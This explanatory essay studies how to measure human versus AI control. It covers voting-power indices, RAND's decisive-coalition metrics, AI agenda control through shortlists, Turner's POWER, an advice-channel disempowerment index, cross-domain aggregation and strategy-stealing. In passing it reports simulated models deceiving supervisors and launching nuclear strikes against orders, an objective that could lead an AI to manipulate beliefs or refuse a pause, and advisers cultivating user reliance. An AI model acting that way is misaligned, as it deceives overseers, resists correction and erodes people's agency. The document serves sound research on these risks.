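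A second objection is that the indices leave out what members want. If Cleo would never side with Ann, Ann could pass nothing without Ben, and Ben, with his 49 votes, would have as much power as Ann. Some researchers have therefore built preferences into their indices. Petróczy describes a study of the IMF in which Aleskerov and colleagues considered which countries were likely to work together. They found that when decisions needed 85% of the votes, the group of countries that the Netherlands represented had more power than the United States, contrary to the standard indices.

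People can also get the outcomes they want without influencing them. If humans agreed with a dominant AI bloc on everything, they would win every vote, but their votes would change nothing, like the instructions of the investor who always asks for what the AI would have done anyway.

Leaving out preferences can still be sensible when nobody knows them. The designer of a constitution cannot predict what its members will want in 50 years, and it may be even harder to predict what future AI systems will want. For an existing body with a long voting record, Gelman and colleagues recommend estimating power from that record instead.

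The indices also require known, fixed rules for who may vote, how many votes each member has and how many a proposal needs. A party with enough power may be able to change these rules or decide which proposals reach a vote. Leech notes that shareholders' power matters when the agenda is set, before any meeting takes place. If AI systems wrote every proposal that a human board considered, the humans could have 100% of the voting power and still choose only among options the AI systems had prepared.

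### Which assumption fits which domain

In arguing that humans with aligned AI could match the strategies of unaligned AI, Christiano treats influence as roughly proportional to resources. The indices and contest functions show that this is most reasonable when people can divide what they are deciding about. A group with 40% of the money in a competitive market can buy about 40% of the goods, or fund about 40% of the research projects, without anyone else's agreement. The assumption is less reasonable for a decision that applies to everyone, such as a law, or for a prize that only one side can win.

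| Setting | Suitable assumption | What a united 40% obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Buying goods or funding separate projects | Influence is proportional to resources | About 40% of them |
| Majority vote, others dispersed and voting independently | Banzhaf index | The deciding vote nearly every time |
| Majority vote, others dispersed with opinions that swing widely | Shapley–Shubik index | The deciding vote about two thirds of the time |
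| Majority vote against a united 60% | Count the decisive coalitions | No influence on the result |
| War, or a market that one company will dominate | Contest function with *m* above 1 | A 31% chance of winning if *m* is 2, or 23% if *m* is 3 |

The results in the last column are in different units, so averaging them would mean little. Some activities also fit more than one row. For example, money spent on groceries buys a proportional amount of food, but money spent on lobbying may help win a single vote that changes the rules for every grocer. Any report of the human share of votes or resources should therefore also include how the decisions are made, how large the biggest blocs are and how often their members act together.

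## Measures based on who can decide an outcome

Some researchers start from the rules for making a decision instead of from votes or wealth, because the rules affect influence so much. Moon and Boudreaux analyse which groups of people and AI systems could decide the outcome in their report for RAND. Other researchers measure what a person could still achieve, either across many possible goals or while relying on an AI adviser.

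### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux built their model on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into decisions. In the theory's standard set-up, each decider ranks a set of options, and a rule converts the rankings into a choice. A coalition of deciders is decisive for one option over another if the group prefers that option whenever everyone in the coalition does, whatever the other deciders want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux add AI systems to the deciders and examine how the decisive coalitions change.

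Three proposed metrics measure who can decide an outcome. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, which describes which groups can settle which choices. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, or how many deciders have to agree. The third is the mix of humans and AI systems in those minimal coalitions. All three can vary between choices in the same organisation, since a treasurer may be able to approve small purchases alone while selling a building takes a majority of the board.

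If a town committee of five people chooses the site of a new clinic by majority vote, it has 16 decisive coalitions: ten groups of three, five groups of four, and the whole committee. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, and everyone in them is human.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI could erode human control. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. For example, AI tools might take over so much of a town committee's work that the town abolishes the committee's seats one at a time.

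| Human seats | Votes needed | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | People in each minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The composition stays at 100% human throughout, so only the other two metrics show the loss. A decision that once needed three people's agreement now needs one person's. Something similar could happen to a state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI-run bureaucracy would let leaders avoid human checks and balances. A ruler who no longer needed officials' cooperation could form a minimal coalition alone.

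The metrics also have to cover decisions that never reach the committee. If software approves nine out of ten planning applications by itself, a metric based on the committee's coalitions covers only the remaining one in ten.

In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become deciders themselves. The next table shows what happens if they take over the committee's five seats one at a time, while a decision still needs three votes.

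| AI seats | Average human share of a minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Minimal coalitions with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 10 |

The average human share falls by 20 percentage points each time an AI system replaces a person, but people's ability to decide without AI falls much faster at first. The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, and the third gives the AI systems a majority. Moon and Boudreaux intend their metrics to detect nonlinear changes like this.

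Adding AI seats without removing people reduces human control more slowly. If two AI systems joined the five humans, a decision would need four votes, and five of the committee's 35 minimal coalitions would still be all human. AI systems would need six seats to outvote all five people.

Neither table accounts for the extra influence of a bloc, such as two AI members that are copies of one model and always vote together.

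### AI control of the agenda

An AI system can also influence a decision without having a vote, by affecting which options people see. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI agenda control. Bachrach and Baratz had already described in 1962 how people exercise power by keeping options from being considered, as Oberman (2026) recounts in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*.

Suppose the town has 20 possible sites for its clinic, and an AI system picks three for the committee of five humans to consider. Three members, enough to win the vote, would have chosen the old railway yard, but the AI leaves it out, so the committee chooses another site. Anyone who examined only the final vote would find the same ten minimal coalitions as before, all 100% human.

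This can happen even if the AI has no preference about the result. Of the 1,140 possible shortlists of three sites, only 171 include the railway yard, so a random shortlist would leave it out 85% of the time. An AI that knew the members' preferences could control the result almost completely. If all five ranked the sites in the same order, the AI could list their 18th, 19th and 20th choices, and they would vote unanimously for the 18th. In this way it could get any site chosen except the two they liked least.

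The metrics do detect the change if they cover the whole process instead of only the vote. All five members together can no longer guarantee that the railway yard will win, because the AI can leave it off the list. A decisive coalition now needs the AI and any three members. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each is 75% human instead of 100%, and the AI has a veto because it belongs to all of them. The result therefore depends on whether the analyst thinks the decision begins with the list or with the vote.

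Governments also have to judge who decides an outcome when they regulate AI. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the US Department of Homeland Security for using human review of AI tools' output as a reason to avoid labelling the tools high-risk. In one example, immigration agents use an app to map potential deportation targets in an area. Even if people make every later decision, the map can affect whom they consider. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often such tools change a decision.

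Human staff have always prepared shortlists too, and no committee can examine every plot of land in a town. The committee would keep more control if it could see the full list and add to it, or if it set the criteria and could check that the AI had applied them.

The committee could also reverse the order by ruling out sites first and letting an AI choose among the rest. *Where Should Society Draw the Line* (2026) studies how to combine individual opinions into collective consent, in which society rules out only the options it finds indefensible. Any number of options may pass, including all or none. If the committee ruled out 12 of the 20 sites, it could not end up with one it had rejected, but it also couldn't ensure that the AI would choose the railway yard from the remaining eight.

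### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the loss of human control, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every other decisive coalition must then contain this one, so each member of the minimal coalition has a veto and nobody outside it has any influence.

In the interview RAND published, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave this state. The AI systems would be in control, so they would have to agree to give power back. People might also have lost the skills to take over. Removing AI from so many decision-making structures would also be expensive and complicated.

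These reasons are plausible if the coalition consists of AI systems, but the formal condition doesn't require that. A committee of five humans that decides everything unanimously also has a single minimal coalition, made up of all five members, yet they have not lost control to AI.

Humans can also lose all control before a group reaches the end state. If AI systems replace the five humans and still decide by majority vote, the committee still has ten minimal coalitions. Unless the AI systems always agree, and so act as a single decider, the committee is no closer to the end state than before. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore a useful warning only when reported with who is in them.

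Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured how easily a group can act under its rules as the fraction of all possible coalitions that are decisive. For five people, this is 16 out of 32 (0.5) under majority rule and 1 out of 32 (about 0.03) under unanimity. When an AI controls the shortlist, there are six participants, and 16 of the 64 possible coalitions are decisive (0.25). Coleman cautioned that the rules help predict how people will behave but are not enough on their own.

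### Warning signs and agency audits

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to make decisions, and how many kinds of task AI has authority over. These trends could reveal changes even when the formal rules stay the same. They are more informative together, since a low override rate alone doesn't prove that people are rubber-stamping. If the clinic committee went from rejecting one shortlist in five to one in 50 while its meetings shrank from two hours to 15 minutes, the members would probably be checking less.

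Developers already test whether new AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but Boudreaux knows of no similar way to assess the models' effect on human agency. As of June 2026, RAND was developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to estimate how each new model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux want such tests to detect whether AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the available options.

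An audit of the model alone would be incomplete, because a model's effect depends on the job it does. The same model could write the minutes for one committee and choose the shortlist for another. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that organisations using AI track coalitions over time, consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and test whether they could restore human decision-making. The clinic committee could run this test by choosing one site a year without AI, from a list it drew up itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, could also include the composition of coalitions among its measures of AI risk.

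### POWER as an average over possible goals

A committee that sees three sites can do less than one that sees 20, no matter who votes. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define a quantity called POWER that measures this difference. They were studying when AI agents would tend to seek power, but the definition applies to any decision-maker.

The definition uses a simple mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. A goal assigns a score to every state. For each goal, Turner and colleagues calculate the highest total score that the agent could expect from its current state, then average over many possible goals:

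POWER = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × average of (best expected total − score of the current state)

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later scores less weight than earlier ones. The formula subtracts the score of the current state because the agent has no control over where it starts. Multiplying by (1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ* converts the total into an average score per step.

If the committee chooses one site permanently, the formula reduces to the average score of the best available site. Suppose the members have the same goals, and each site's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. With *k* sites to choose from, the committee's POWER is *k* ÷ (*k* + 1), which is 0.95 with all 20 sites, 0.75 with three and 0.5 with one. Cutting the list from 20 to three lowers POWER by about a fifth, even though humans still cast every vote.

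The calculation for three sites assumes that the shortlist is unrelated to what the committee wants. An AI that knew the committee's goals could choose a shortlist that served the committee much better or much worse.

| Sites the committee sees | Average score of its choice |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.95 |
| Three chosen at random | 0.75 |
| Its three favourites | 0.95 |
| The three it likes least | 0.14 |

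An analyst who knew only that the committee saw three sites would give it a POWER of 0.75 in each of the last three cases. To distinguish the cases, the analyst also needs to know how the AI selects the sites.

POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a state an agent can never leave gets the maximum POWER if the agent's only possible goal is to be there. It is not obvious which goals humanity might have, or how likely each one is. Oberman adds that POWER counts luck as control. If every site in the town scored at least 0.9, a committee would have a POWER of at least 0.9 even if only one site were available to it.

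The basic definition assumes that the agent always acts in the best possible way, although Turner and colleagues relax this in an appendix. Because of this assumption, someone holding Krueger's remote control for the universe would score highly even though its buttons are unexplained. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham respond to this kind of problem with a metric that accounts for what people know about an AI's actions and how they expect others to behave. They also combine different people's scores over time.

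Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems should try to increase this metric. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores a similar objective and finds that it might lead an AI to manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse a request to pause. The objective also leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power. A measure of a town's control would need to include this ability, because a resident who can persuade the neighbours has more influence over the clinic than one who can't.

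### The advice-channel index

An AI that only gives advice appears to leave people in control, because they can ignore it. Oberman models what happens if they gradually stop doing so. One example is a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions and a year later can no longer find the way alone. In the model, reliance is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes after each round of advice:

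new reliance = (1 − *δ*) × old reliance + *η* × (1 − old reliance)

Here *η* measures how strongly a message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and *δ* measures how quickly it fades. If *η* is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one message, 19% after two and 65% after ten.

Oberman's index of disempowerment is the value that the person could have obtained alone at the start, minus the value they can expect now that they have the adviser. "Value" means success at what the person originally wanted. The calculation has three parts:

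index = displacement + lost guarantee − benefit from the adviser's goodwill

Displacement is the harm that earlier advice has already done to the person's position. The lost guarantee is the difference between what they could now achieve alone and what they could be sure of achieving whatever the adviser said. The last part is a credit for how much better the adviser does than this worst case.

In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task, worth 1 to them, and an easy one, worth 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. Suppose they now follow the advice 40% of the time.

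| Value per round | Adviser recommends the easy task | Adviser recommends the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| What the person would get alone | 1 | 1 |
| What they can guarantee with the adviser | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| What they actually get | 0.6 | 1 |
| Index | 0.4 | 0 |

The index is 0 with the well-meaning adviser, although the person would be just as vulnerable if its advice changed. Pettit and Sparrow worry about this dependence on goodwill. Anyone who uses the index to measure control should therefore also report the guarantee.

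The example has no displacement because each choice is separate, but in other cases displacement can be large even when reliance is low. Suppose an adviser keeps encouraging a student to leave a course that doesn't readmit people, and the student has a 10% chance of acting on the advice each time. After ten rounds, there is about a 65% chance that the student has left. Limiting reliance to 10% would not undo this.

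Oberman also shows why an adviser might encourage reliance. Suppose developers reward the adviser for users' approval, and users approve more of its advice when they rely on it. A message that builds reliance then lowers approval at first but raises it by more later. With one set of numbers, the best strategy includes such messages in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15 or fewer. A test that used only short sessions could therefore miss the problem.

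Wiping the assistant's memory after each session may not solve this. The result assumes that the user's reliance also returns to zero, but a real user's habits could carry over into the next session.

The model leaves out several kinds of loss. It compares the person with their original, unaided self and doesn't account for skills lost through disuse. It doesn't cover changes in what the person wants, so it wouldn't detect an adviser who persuaded someone to prefer the easy task. It also excludes people who use the advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. Its guarantees apply to one relationship at a time, while millions of people may rely on the same adviser.

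### Collecting the data

| Measure | Data it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's coalition metrics | Who decides, under what rules, and who selects the options | Persuasion, and how people actually vote |
| POWER | The available options, the results of each action and the range of possible goals | Whether people have a real choice and know how to use it |
| Advice-channel index | What the person originally wanted, how often they follow advice, and their results with and without it | Lost skills, changed wants and effects across many users |

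The coalition metrics are probably easiest to apply to a board, a court or a parliament, where the rules are already written down. They are much harder to apply to a housing market, where thousands of separate choices determine the rent and nobody votes on it. Researchers can calculate POWER exactly for small simulated worlds, but for a real town they would have to guess most of the inputs.

Experiments could fill some of the gaps. To measure agenda control, the clinic committee could choose from all 20 sites in a random sample of decisions, without seeing the AI's shortlist. If the committee chose a site outside the shortlist in 15 of 50 cases, the shortlist would have changed the result about 30% of the time.

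For the advice-channel index, researchers could withdraw a person's AI adviser during randomly chosen weeks and compare the person's results with and without it. This would show how well the person manages alone now, but not how well they managed before they had the adviser. If their skills had already faded, the experiment would underestimate the loss. Researchers would therefore need to test people before they start using an AI adviser, which is no longer possible for many people who already have one.

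## Whether one number can cover economic, military and political control

Suppose people direct 80% of a country's economy, 60% of its political decisions and 10% of its armed forces, and AI systems direct the rest. Combining these figures into one overall share of control requires a common unit, a weight for each domain, and a rule for how much control in one domain makes up for a lack of it in another.

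### Units, weights and substitution

Shares of the economy and the army can be averaged because neither has units, but a tenth of one may matter more than a tenth of the other. The weights in the average have to reflect how much each share matters, and people can reasonably disagree about that. With 60% of the weight on the economy, 30% on politics and 10% on the military, the country's average is 0.67. If the economy and the military swap weights, it is 0.32.

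Even with equal weights, the result depends on the rule.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 3 | 0.50 | A gain in one domain makes up for an equal loss in another |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.36 | Doubling one share makes up for halving another |
| Minimum | Smallest of the three | 0.10 | Nothing makes up for the weakest domain |

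If the human share of the armed forces fell from 0.1 to 0.05, people could keep the arithmetic mean at 0.50 by raising their share of the economy from 0.8 to 0.85. To keep the geometric mean at 0.36, they would need, for example, the whole economy and 96% of political decisions. The minimum would fall to 0.05 regardless of gains elsewhere.

All three rules are versions of one formula, which economists also use to describe how easily machines can replace workers:

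((*x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ + *z*ᵖ) ÷ 3)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* approaches negative infinity. When *p* is −1, the example gives 0.23. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how easily one kind of control can replace another.

The choice of rule can change which of two countries looks better off. If people in a second country direct 40% of every domain, its score is 0.4 under all three rules. That is lower than the first country's score under the arithmetic mean, but higher under the other two rules.

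The arithmetic mean is hard to defend at the extremes. People who directed the whole economy and every political decision, but none of the armed forces, would score 0.67, although they might keep that control only as long as the army allowed it. The geometric mean and the minimum would both be 0, which seems too low if the army is small and depends on the civilian economy for fuel.

### Power over whom, and to do what

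Political scientists have argued about similar problems for decades. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl treated power as a relation between people, like the power over others that Bales describes. The amount of power that A has over B is a difference between two probabilities:

amount of power = chance that B acts if A intervenes − chance that B acts if A does not

Dahl imagines a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so the teacher's power is the difference, 0.98. This figure covers one student and one book. A fuller account would also give the power's scope (the range of things the teacher can get people to do) and the number of people the teacher has power over.

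Dahl found no satisfactory way to combine different kinds of power into one scale. In his example, a professor can almost always get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon exam, while the police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought that researchers could not say who has more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable, and that this decision depends on the purpose of the research.

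He and two colleagues, March and Nasatir, ranked 34 US senators by their apparent influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy. Of the 11 senators in the top group on foreign policy, only three were also in the top group on tax and economic policy, and four were in the bottom group. A single ranking would have hidden most of these differences. The data were weak, though, because the researchers had to infer influence from how senators voted. A senator who waited to see which side was winning and then joined it would have looked powerful.

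Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) applied the argument to relations between countries, asking why strong states so often fail to get their way. Baldwin compared these states to players holding a fine bridge hand in a game of poker, and thought this more accurate than the usual explanation, that they had good cards and played them badly. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't exchange that ability for the leadership of the developing world. Some political resources are easier to convert than others, but none is nearly as easy to convert as money.

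A resource can even do harm in the wrong setting. Baldwin notes that threatening voters with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a mayoral election. None of the three rules in the table can represent this, because under each a larger share in one domain raises the total or leaves it unchanged.

Baldwin also rejected the idea that force is the ultimate form of power, since states settle most of their disputes without using or threatening it. This is a reason not to give military control most of the weight by default. But Baldwin accepted that force is critically important in some situations, and a struggle between people and AI systems over who governs might be one of them. An analyst who follows Baldwin therefore has to specify the situation before choosing the weights.

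### Indexes of national power

Researchers have built single indexes of national power anyway. One of the best known, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), is the plain average of a country's share of the world total in six components: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. The table shows two imaginary countries with the same score.

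| Share of world total | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 5% |
| Urban population | 16% | 6% |
| Military personnel | 12% | 5% |
| Military spending | 4% | 18% |
| Iron and steel production | 4% | 12% |
| Energy consumption | 4% | 14% |
| **CINC score** | **10%** | **10%** |

Three of the six components count people, so a large, poor country can score as high as a much richer one. Beckley (2018) argued in *The power of nations* that such indicators exaggerate the wealth and military power of populous, poor countries because they leave out the costs of feeding, governing and protecting the population. Beckley proposed subtracting these costs, and used GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough substitute. If two countries each have a GDP of $1 trillion, but one has 100 million people and the other 20 million, the less populous country scores five times as high.

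Beckley tested the idea on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. The net measure predicted their outcomes more accurately than gross indicators did. He also used it in studies that leading journals had recently published, and the statistical models in most of those studies then fitted their data better. A better fit to old data doesn't guarantee better predictions, but any index of power should be tested against outcomes, as this one was.

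CINC does poorly on a similar test. Kenkel and Carroll report in *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the capability ratio, which compares two countries' CINC scores, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. They used machine learning to build a better predictor. The same method would not work for the human share of control, because it needs a long record of contests with known winners, and no such record exists for contests between people and AI systems.

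Faults in the data also affect a better formula. Kitchen (2026) points out in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014, when statisticians updated their method. Beckley's formula in effect squares GDP, so Nigeria's score would have risen to about 3.6 times its previous level without any change in the country.

Kitchen accepts that indexes like CINC are useful for building theories about the balance of power, but considers it a mistake to read them as measures of a country's general ability to impose its will. The choice of components and weights is essentially arbitrary, and there is no common standard for comparing, say, diplomats with artillery. Kitchen recommends assessing each domain separately.

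### The case for one number

Kitchen argues that combining different kinds of power would be less of a problem if they converted easily into each other, or if a single issue dominated, so that analysts could weight each kind by how much it helped with that issue. Human disempowerment may come closer to meeting these conditions than ordinary diplomacy does.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence moves between the economy, culture and the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI systems that directed a large part of the economy could do the same, and the human share of political control would then fall soon after the economic share. Attempts to help people economically can also weaken them politically. Paying citizens an income from taxes on AI companies would restore some of their spending power but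 make them dependent on the state. Somebody who looked only at the economy would record a recovery and miss the political harm.

Other remedies can also reduce one source of influence while increasing another. A state could regulate AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, but that would give it more power over what they see and hear. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would make it more vulnerable to AI influence if AI had already changed what they believed.

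These examples show that the domains are connected, but they don't give the conversion rate between domains that an average would need. Kulveit and colleagues describe the connections as "agnostic to human values", so they can spread either gains or losses in human control. If people could use a strong position in the economy to regain political control, their overall position would be better than the arithmetic mean implies. If losses spread instead, it would be closer to the lowest domain score. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to spread by default. Instead of a single index, they recommend separate metrics for each system and measures of the channels between them, such as AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation.

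The obvious candidate for a dominant issue is whether people could take back control they had lost. An analyst could weight each domain by how much control of it would help them do so. This gives the weights a purpose, but estimating them would require a theory of how people would regain control.

Choosing between policies can also require comparing different kinds of control. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would raise the human share of military control from 0.1 to 0.2, and the second would raise the human share of political control from 0.6 to 0.7.

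| Rule | After the military programme | After the political programme |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Geometric mean | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Ministers who choose between the programmes are judging the programmes' relative importance, whether or not they write that judgement down. A published formula at least lets critics see the judgement and dispute it. But a formula made for this decision may not suit other decisions.

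A single figure is also easier to forecast. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the overall share will be below 0.5 in 2035, and anyone could later check their accuracy. Separate forecasts for each domain don't show how the domains move together. If each of three domains has a 20% chance of falling below some level, the chance that all three do so is 0.8% if they are independent and 20% if they always fall together. Given the links that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the true figure is probably well above 0.8%. However, forecasters could account for this without an index by estimating the chance that all three fall below the level.

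### The domain that fails first

An average can stay the same while people lose control of something vital. The first row of the next table shows the imaginary country five years earlier.

| | Economic | Political | Military | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years ago | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Today | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Anyone who followed only the arithmetic mean would conclude that nothing had happened. The geometric mean falls, but a reader would need the three shares to know that the problem is in the armed forces. Any single score for human influence has this limitation, including the number between 0 and 1 that Sienicki and Sienicki use for human agency.

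The minimum would show the decline, but it depends entirely on the lowest reading, which may be the least reliable. If the true military share could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.3, the minimum could be off by a factor of six, while the arithmetic mean would range only from 0.48 to 0.57. The minimum can also fall when analysts divide a domain more finely. If the political share of 0.6 consists of 0.9 for the legislature and 0.3 for the courts, listing them separately adds a score of 0.3 even though nobody has lost any control.

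The range for the military share is wide because good evidence is scarce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains why armed forces have strong incentives to replace human operators but gives no figure for how much of their activity people still direct. Researchers would have to agree on how to define that share before they could estimate it.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it will be to measure military control with one number. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to notify his superiors of an attack, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Machines had done almost all the detecting, so a count of tasks would have put the human share near 0, even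 though Petrov's judgement may have prevented a nuclear war. A useful measure would have to record whether someone in that position still has the time, information and freedom to disobey.

Outsiders would find it difficult to check whether an AI system recommends targets or effectively chooses them. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it gave off, but no comparable instrument exists for AI's role in targeting. The paper suggests monitoring how much computing power armed forces use for AI, because outsiders might be able to verify it, and proposes research into whether it tracks the risks. But two armies with the same amount of computing power for AI could give their officers very different roles.

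The paper describes some evidence on whether AI systems would follow orders. Xu and colleagues (2025) put 12 language models in simulated high-stakes settings, where some of the models deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders. The models are now old, and simulations don't show what happens in real command systems. The results are a reason not to count a weapon as human-directed merely because a person is formally in charge of it, but they can't be used to calculate the share of military control that humans hold.

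If researchers report economic, military and political control separately, they can show that military data are missing by giving a range or leaving that figure blank. A single index needs a value for every component, so whoever calculates it has to guess the missing value or drop the domain, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

### Which humans hold the share

If ten people directed every company, government and army in the world, the human share of control would be 100% in every domain. It would also be 100% if billions of people shared that control, so neither an average nor three separate numbers would show the difference.

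*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers how AI might concentrate power in a small group. Power is already uneven. The three richest men are together worth more than $1 trillion, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country produces more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company produces as much as 1%. Large projects have also needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A small group with a large AI workforce would need to persuade fewer people.

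Gains in one domain lead to gains in another, and people who control what others know are harder to oppose. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, an AI company gets three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development, and also supplies the council's AI advisers. Humans fill all nine seats throughout, but within a few years executives from that company and another control what the other members learn, and the two companies' AI systems draft most of the proposals.

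Whether the measure should fall in such cases depends on the question. For someone who wants to know whether AI systems have taken control from humanity, 100% may be the right answer. For someone who wants to know whether most people can affect their own future, it is badly misleading. Publishing a second number alongside the share would serve both. A simple option is the effective number of holders, which economists and political scientists use to describe how concentrated a market or a parliament is:

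effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squares of each holder's share)

If ten people each have 10% of the control, the effective number is 10. If one of them has 91% and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.2. The formula treats every holder as independent, so it overstates the number if several holders always act together.

The distinction matters most for the armed forces. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways soldiers and police keep a government tied to its population. The government has to avoid antagonising the people who protect it, or the communities they come from, and individuals can refuse orders. If a ruler replaced 100,000 soldiers with weapons that obeyed only the ruler, the human share of military control could remain at 1, but no one would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

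## Whether a starting share is kept in competition with AI

People still direct most of the world's resources, but their share today doesn't show how much of it they could keep. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) set out an argument that people could keep nearly all of it, even in competition with unaligned AI systems, which have goals that people don't share. The argument depends on people being able to match whatever those systems do to gain influence.

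### Ninety-nine groups against one

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The argument has four steps:

1. Humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources.
2. Each group uses the same strategy for gaining influence as the AI.
3. The AI and the 99 groups start with equal resources and behave in the same way, so on average each ends up with 1% of the influence.
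4. Together, humans therefore end up with an average of 99%.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, mathematicians can show that the second player has no strategy that always wins, because the first player could use it too. Christiano assumes only that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group of similar size has a comparable one. The human groups don't have to watch the AI and copy each move, which would leave them a step behind.

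The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares humanity to a hedge fund that has $1 million and accidentally gives $100,000 of it to a competitor. If the fund splits its remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds that invest the way the competitor does, it can expect to keep 90% of the combined money. It would lose almost everything only if it also grew more slowly than its competitor afterward. In the same way, accidentally handing some influence to AI would not be enough to disempower humanity.

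A starting split of 99 to 1 between people and unaligned AI is optimistic. If developers didn't know how to make AI serve people but used it everywhere anyway, unaligned systems would soon control far more than 1%. The split is more likely if most AI serves people and a few developers build unaligned systems by accident or out of malice.

### Taylor's result on unit-sum games

Christiano took the argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total among them. The division can also depend on a fact that nobody knows, such as where the oil is. A game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap payoffs.

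Taylor's main theorem concerns a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows the other side's strategy, it can expect to get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. It does this by forming *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the other side, that each follow the other side's strategy. By symmetry, the other side can expect no more than any of these groups, so it can expect at most 1/*k* of the total. For example, a coalition with 99% of the players can expect to get at least 99% of the total.

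The guarantee can be lower than the coalition's share of the players.

| Coalition's share of players | Share it can be sure to expect |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 99% | 99% |

A five-player game shows why a team with 60% of the players can guarantee itself only half of the pot. Each player puts in $1 and picks red or blue, and whoever is in the smaller group shares the $5. Suppose two players team up against the other three, and one picks red and the other blue. If the three all pick the same colour, they get nothing. Their best choice is to split two and one, so that the smaller group has one player from each team and each gets $2.50. The third member of the larger team doesn't help, because that player always ends up in the larger group and loses.

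Minorities have no such guarantee. Imagine that 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those who pick the most popular number share the pot. A coalition of 51 can secretly agree on a random number and all pick it. The other 49 have a 1% chance of guessing it, so the coalition can expect more than 99% of the pot. The theorem's guarantee would therefore cover humans who held 99% of the world's resources, but not humans who held 49%.

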